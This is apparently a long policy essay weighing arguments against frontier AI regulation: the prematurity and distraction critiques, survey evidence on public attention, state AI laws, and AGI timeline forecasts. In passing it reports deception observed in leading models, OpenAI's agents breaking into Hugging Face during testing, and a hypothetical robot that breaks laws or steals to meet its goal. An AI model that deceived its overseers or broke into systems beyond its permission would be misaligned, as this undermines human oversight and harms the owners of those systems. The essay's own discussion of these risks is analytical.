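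Narayanan and Kapoor reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as requiring licenses to build or distribute models and banning the release of open ones. They doubt that governments could enforce these measures, since the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. They also think the measures would make society more fragile. If a handful of companies supply every model, one flaw can affect everything built on those models, as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. And if someone leaks a restricted model, a government that relied on restriction has no other protection in place.

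The AI Futures Project, which wrote the very rapid progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that governments can respond faster to a shock when nobody controls the technology. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* asks whether officials who wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack would find it easier to do so with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example works well for emergencies in which the government needs to cut someone off, but it is less helpful when the government needs many hospitals and utilities to repair their own systems.

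Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is coming. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 thought the government was overstepping its authority because its justifications convinced only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises. Similarly, they distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because they think nobody has solid grounds for the numbers.

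However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose frontier regulation as such. They think several measures would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 has all three. In case their forecast is wrong, they also want policymakers to prepare to change course. Their long timeline therefore leads them to reject licensing but accept much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

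### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but asks what follows if its case for slow diffusion is wrong. He worries about recursive self-improvement, and cites Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of it by 2028 at 60%. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they did not turn themselves into other technologies. If AI did improve itself, it could rapidly develop capabilities that strain economies, laws and governments, and the first country to achieve this might gain a lasting advantage.

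Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson accepts their view of the labor market but thinks AI is abnormally dangerous because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee. They say he thinks this justifies the government in keeping some products off the market. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) had made a similar criticism, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

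They answered by separating two arguments that many readers had combined. Their forecast for jobs is based on slow diffusion, because a company has to buy products and reorganize its work before AI can replace anyone. Their view of misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, because they say an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI.

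This concession matters for the case against regulation because a thief with a model that finds software flaws doesn't need a procurement department or a change in the law. He can try it the day it comes out. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, it doesn't follow that rules against catastrophic misuse can wait decades too. To show that they can, an opponent of regulation has to show that defenders will keep up with attackers, or that the rules would not help defenders.

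Slow diffusion could even make misuse worse, because most defenders are organizations. A hospital that wants better security has to find the money, choose a product and train its staff, and the same steps delay AI's economic benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. Biological attacks are a partial exception, because the attacker is also delayed by having to obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and learn practical skills that nobody writes down.

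Slow adoption does support Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism that humans will keep control of AI. They argue that organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they reason, it would never be given important work. This argument assumes that organizations will be careful and that a system that behaves well in small tasks will also behave well in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can address.

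### What counts as an extraordinary intervention

Since Thompson had not defined the "extraordinary" measures he had in mind, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed three marks of their own:

- The measure is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
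- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure can count without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. The three state laws look fairly ordinary by this standard, because legislatures passed them in the usual way and they do not keep any model off the market. A federal license for open models would have the first two marks even if Congress voted for it. But the second mark fits misuse better than accidents, because a developer that loses control of its own system is directly responsible for the result.

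Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason for resisting such measures is the effort and government control they would require. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only months, they argue, governments should use those months to strengthen defenses. To gain more time, a government would have to go further, from licensing models to controlling which research people may publish, and then repeat the effort for the next dangerous digital technology.

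They also cite past attempts to restrict information and software. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed was much narrower. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

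Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas AI agents can now also plan and carry out the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

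They do not reject every restriction. They put voluntary testing of models before release fairly low on their scale and say that, if done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider American export controls on chips a modest measure, though not an effective way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Their case is weakest on politics. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local institutions to act. They concede that the federal government is not known for doing this well and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. Restricting a few companies is simpler. If Washington will not build the defenses, a legislator is choosing between imperfect restrictions and very little protection, and their argument that resilience works better is less useful to her.

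### The companies that adopt AI first

Several critics think Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will set the pace, while the essay's examples come from cautious ones such as hospitals. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. It also cites the social network X, which in 2025 released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, that began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took the chatbot down briefly and then brought it back. The episode is evidence against the expectation that organizations will test a system thoroughly before they trust it.

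Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such statistics combine risky uses with routine ones. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides' figures are so far apart that the surveys probably measured different things, and neither set shows how quickly doctors are handing real decisions to AI.

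The critics have a stronger case about the AI companies themselves. The AI Futures Project expects three groups to matter most: the AI companies, the government and the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left out of their analysis. Inside an AI company, the four stages nearly merge. The people who invent a method can build a tool from it, use the tool the same afternoon and reorganize their own work around it. They have no outside customers to train and few regulators to satisfy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code. The critique accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals little about the technology itself.

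If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could leap ahead before most of the economy has adopted even the previous generation of systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this would produce superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie in the outside world and cannot be removed by better technical design. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He also said that AI was forcing programmers and AI researchers to adapt before lawyers or journalists. STABL now plans to measure progress toward self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues report that in its first tests, expert reviewers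 rejected the papers AI agents produced when given open-ended research to do.

Even if a company's models suddenly improve, obstacles in the outside world slow their effect on the economy, because the company still has to wait for clinical trials and persuade its customers to change how they work. This argument is weaker when applied to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a product for the public to adopt.

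### Common ground with the authors of AI 2027

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, three *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together and written the first draft.

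The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least fifty years.

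They agreed that AI might surpass human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that they would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website in late 2029. They also wrote that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks wrong for mathematics, since an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry in May 2026.

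They agree on policy more than their different dates would suggest. All of them want stronger protection for whistleblowers and a law that makes frontier developers disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to evaluate the safety of AI systems during training and at the end of it. Illinois asks for less, since its auditors check whether a company has complied with the law. The AI Futures Project had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents".

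They also agree that rapid AI improvement inside a company, kept secret, would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would go as far as the others fear, but in Asterisk both sides urged companies to disclose quickly what their newest systems can do, how they control them and what has gone wrong. To serve this purpose, a disclosure rule would have to cover models that a company is using only internally, before diffusion has begun.

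## The case that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor think many catastrophic-risk rules are badly timed or badly aimed. People who make the distraction argument add that talk of catastrophe is itself harmful because it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Some of them want much tighter regulation of AI companies, while others use the argument to oppose catastrophic-risk bills.

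### Critics who want more regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, publicly objected to the letter within days.

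They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted people to look instead at the companies building AI, which they accused of exploiting workers, centralizing power and increasing inequality. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The Future of Life Institute answered that it too recognized discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers as real effects of AI systems "of any capability". Both sides therefore agreed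 that present harms were serious, but disagreed about whether a campaign on future AI would come at the expense of work on them.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave a longer list of harms in Scientific American later that year, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, developed the argument further in a 2025 chapter on AGI as a myth. The institute argues that talk of AGI arriving soon gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already live with, as though the race to build AGI had its own momentum. It accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of helping American companies win that race through investment, executive authority and inaction. It also criticizes people who warn of extinction, arguing that by describing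 flawed systems as all-powerful, they attract interest in the industry's products, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

AI Now is also concerned with who is treated as an expert. If AGI is about to transform all work, engineers seem like the authorities on hospitals and schools, and the people who work there are sidelined. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. AI Now thinks the abstract promise of AGI makes these fights harder to win.

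Most of this damage comes from the belief that powerful AI is *near*. AI Now disputes that belief, but its complaint is a poor reason to reject frontier laws. Officials who want to win a race with China have generally wanted fewer rules for AI companies, including fewer on present harms. President Trump's order against "onerous" state AI laws, for example, threatens frontier statutes as well as anti-bias ones. The frontier laws also require transparency, as Gebru and her colleagues asked, though about different dangers.

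### Critics of catastrophic-risk bills

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Like Ng, she wrote mostly about the burdens on developers, open-source projects and universities in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She then called it most alarming that the bill "does not address" harms such as bias and deepfakes.

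Li's complaint is that SB 1047 left out bias and deepfakes. A law against drunk driving also leaves out potholes, but that does not mean it stops anyone from repairing them. To show that the bill was a distraction, Li would have to show that it was preventing California from passing something on bias and deepfakes, and she did not claim that. She also made no forecast about powerful AI. She wrote that she was not against governing AI and offered to work with the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on something better.

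Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, came closer to the full argument in a letter to Wiener the same month, posted on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She also called the bill's requirements premature because nobody had yet developed standard tests for whether a model could cause a "critical harm". That gap in the science of testing could exist whether powerful AI was two years away or fifty.

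Business groups made the same argument. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised Lofgren and criticized the bill for not addressing misinformation, discrimination and job losses. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the internet trade association NetChoice and its allies, called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. A group that says present harms deserve priority should be willing to support some law against them. The R Street Institute could not easily make this argument, because it objects to both Colorado's anti-bias law and New York's frontier law.

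Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his 2025 Journal of Cyber Policy article, *Artificial General Intelligence*. This claim goes further than predicting a long timeline. If AGI is an illusion, it will never arrive, and governments should not prepare for it now or later. The state frontier laws would still apply without the concept of AGI, however, because they define catastrophe by injuries and financial damage.

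Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* (2025) links long timelines to the distraction argument, describing AGI as a thought exercise that distracts researchers and policymakers from better-defined near-term goals. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred to prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. This preference concerns what researchers should build, so it isn't evidence that any legislature has neglected present harms.

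### What distraction requires

Talk of catastrophe can distract from present AI harms only if the supply of something useful, such as public attention, committee hearings or grant money, is more or less fixed. The share spent on catastrophe must also be one that would otherwise have gone to present harms rather than to some unrelated subject.

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, collected statements of the distraction argument from that year and found that almost nobody had explained how the distraction would happen. The exception he named was four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate tends to focus on one thing at a time. Grunewald replied that even if attention is finite,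 worry about extinction might draw people away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make them notice other harms from AI. For example, a legislature alarmed by a letter about extinction could set up an AI committee that then spends its time on deepfakes.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who attends AI risk conferences as a skeptic, argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) that a persuasive frame matters a great deal because people with the power to regulate have much less time than their advisers. He thinks warnings of existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists better than skeptics have, partly because decades of science fiction prepared the audience. Words like "safety" are also easy for everyone to support, whereas talk of corporate power sounds partisan. If he is right, a legislature could hold just as many hearings on AI and still discuss the wrong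 things.

Neither mechanism depends on when powerful AI will arrive, so a long timeline cannot show that distraction happens, though it makes distraction worse where it does happen. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill this session and chooses a frontier bill, so a bill on biased hiring software dies in committee. The frontier bill displaced the other one even if powerful AI arrives in 2028. The date affects only whether the legislature made a bad choice. If the legislature instead has time to pass both bills, neither displaces the other, even if powerful AI is a century away. The frontier law might then be a waste of effort, but the person complaining about biased hiring software has lost nothing.

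*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the argument into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, dominance of the policy debate by technology executives, corporate emphasis on the future, and legislation aimed at future systems. Torben Swoboda and his co-authors find little evidence for any of them. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and point out that executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played down the risks of their products. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

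The line between present and future harm is also less clear than both sides tend to assume. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the pause letter, had argued that widespread use of existing AI could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. A rule on the AI that officials use in a crisis would address both present and future harms.

### Testing the public's attention

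Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

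One group of participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the rest saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

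If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who read headlines about existential threats should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Researchers conventionally treat a figure below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

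| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
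| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, they made people slightly *more* worried. The exception is the second study, where worry fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction argument predicts, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. That study's unadjusted p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

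Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, regardless of what they had read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that apocalyptic headlines now dominate the public's view of AI.

But survey participants can rate two dangers highly without giving up anything, while a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Rankings would better reflect that choice, and the first two studies asked for some, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines on paid participants, whereas critics such as Salvaggio worry about years of conferences, briefings and lobbying aimed at officials. None of the experiments measured legislators' agendas. Hoes made a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title when she told the University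 of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Other evidence suggests that warnings of extinction do not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, conclude that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is consistent with the survey experiments, but also with Salvaggio's claim, since legislators can be persuaded by a message that does not move voters.

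Grunewald used Google search data from 2022 and 2023 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. He admits that his model leaves out factors that probably matter. The funding figures are easier to interpret. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Three months later, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the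 people who worry about catastrophe, but he also reports evidence against his conclusion, noting that three of the four roundtables on risk at the British AI safety summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

### What legislatures passed

If frontier bills crowd out other AI laws, the effect should be easiest to see in California, New York and Illinois. All three have also passed laws on present harms.

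California's legislature addressed present harms even in the year it passed SB 1047. In his message vetoing that bill, Governor Newsom noted that the same legislature had sent him proposals on deepfakes, online privacy and disruption to work. In October 2025, a few weeks after he signed the frontier law SB 53, he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. That is the sort of loss one would expect if the distraction argument were right, but the legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that its notice requirements were too unfocused.

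New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, the month before Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act. *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker from the law firm Orrick, lists the RAISE Act beside the recently expanded LOADinG Act, which governs automated decisions by state agencies. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its law against discriminatory AI in hiring and other employment decisions took effect in January 2026, six months before the governor signed the state's frontier law.

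Frontier bills do not dominate AI lawmaking nationally either. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) counts nineteen state AI bills that became law in the first quarter of the year, on subjects including chatbots, health care, education and child safety. The RAISE Act amendments were one of them. Idaho, which has no frontier law, passed one law on conversational AI and another on generative AI in schools. Orrick counted at least nineteen new chatbot bills at the start of the year.

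Frontier laws may also take up less legislative time than their prominence suggests, because states copy one another. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modeled its law on those of California and New York. New York took only about two months to amend its act to match California's, according to IAPP's dates.

This record counts against the idea that a legislature can manage only one kind of AI law, but it does not rule out that the frontier debate displaced some laws on present harms. States with a strong interest in technology may pass more AI laws of every kind, and nobody can observe how many laws on present harms they would have passed without that debate. A bill on bias or surveillance that failed because its supporters or its committee had turned to catastrophe would be better evidence of displacement. Colorado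 replaced its anti-bias act with a weaker one in 2026 without having passed a frontier law, so something other than a frontier law must have been enough to weaken protection against a present harm. Industry pressure is one candidate. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress's failure to pass a law like his on special interests that profit from having no regulation, according to Dougherty.

Counting laws also misses part of AI Now's and Salvaggio's complaints. The chatbot and deepfake laws cover particular products and uses but do little about the concentration of power in a few companies, and Newsom vetoed the bill that would have protected workers from automated management. If the language of safety keeps corporate power and labor out of the discussion, a state could pass a dozen AI laws and still be distracted in Salvaggio's sense. To correct that, legislators would have to add laws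 on those subjects, which they could do without repealing the frontier laws.

To show that frontier bills distract from present harms, opponents need to identify a law on present harms that would pass if a frontier bill failed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had already signed the bills on deepfakes and other known risks that he cited in his veto message, so the veto did not help them pass.

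## Whether powerful AI is still far away

The prematurity argument starts from the factual claim that powerful AI is decades away. This is harder to test than it sounds, partly because a "long" timeline is much shorter than it used to be, as Helen Toner pointed out in *Rising Tide* (2025), the newsletter she started after leaving OpenAI's board. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and they wanted to start preparing at once because safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take years or decades. People with long timelines replied that nothing suggested such AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and that everyone should work on bias, surveillance and labor conditions instead. Even the shorter view needed a long defense. Toner cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to argue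 for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines today. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ten years ago, a forecast of about twenty years would have put him among the people who wanted to start preparing. An official who hears that an expert has long timelines can therefore no longer assume that powerful AI is thirty years away and conclude that there is nothing to prepare for.

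Many people outside the field still use "long timelines" in its original sense. When someone shared Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that long timelines had become short only in technology circles. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, or that people in technology might not know how hard physics is.

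### One panel, two very different dates

In the spring of 2026, experts on AI put the arrival of AGI at 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, put it at 2047. Both figures are medians from a standing panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They are probably the best support a long timeline has at the moment, and they come with a condition. The panelists gave the year in which they expected AGI *if* it arrives before 2100, and the median expert thought there was a 20% chance that it would not. Counting that 20% moves the date later. For the overall chance to reach one half, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%:

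0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5

The experts' median forecasts reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so interpolating between them puts 62.5% in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all.

However, the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In *every* mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and biologists but was only an average therapist would not qualify. Powerful AI only has to match skilled people at *most* mental work, so the same experts would presumably expect it sooner.

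The panel also answered a narrower question about when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so the twenty-year gap between the experts' two dates comes from the difference in the questions rather than a difference in temperament.

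Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition of AGI that is even easier to meet: AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. He points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

| What AI has to do | Whose estimate | When |
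|---|---|---|
| Match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | Mollick | "Almost" there in November 2026 |
| Succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2030 |
| Automate all remote work | Erdil | 2045 |
| Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

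The Metaculus forecast of parity with humans by 2040 also depends on its definition, which is based on exams.

The bottom row of the table is the wrong one to use for a law against catastrophe. The institute's AGI date depends on when AI catches up with good professionals in the last occupation where they still outperform it. AI could become able to do enormous damage in one field, such as breaking into computers, while people are still better in dozens of others, and a legislature has to be ready by then.

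### Forecasts that were too slow

The panel's record so far suggests that its forecast dates are more likely to be too late than too early. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same every year, that forecast implies about 6% a year over fifteen years.

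About one year later, on November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on the proof-checking software and its library, endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The panel's question did not require the AI to work alone.

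A month earlier, AI had also proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI's AI also produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version.

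Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

One forecast in the panel's spring 2026 survey nearly came true before the survey closed. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that it can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

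These misses do not prove that the 2050 date is wrong. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, and people remember surprises better than forecasts that turned out roughly right. Some forecasters have also expected progress too soon. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have since become slightly shorter. Opponents of regulation who cite the 2025 delay should also mention the reversal. Even during the delay, the latest of the three medians that the *AI 2027* team gave in its joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor was 2035, which would have been a short timeline in the old debate.

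A better reason for caution is that the biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. In these fields, developers can train a model on millions of problems and reward it only for correct solutions. Nobody can grade a business plan or a diagnosis automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a sign of this unevenness. Around the time reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on other measures but not on an index of machine-learning puzzles that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on work under such tight limits.

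### Seven times faster, by one measure

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusual data about how its models are improving. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through the later training that turns them into assistants. To calculate it, OpenAI shows a model text it has not seen, in this case some of the company's own code, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces:

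log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*

Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score zero.

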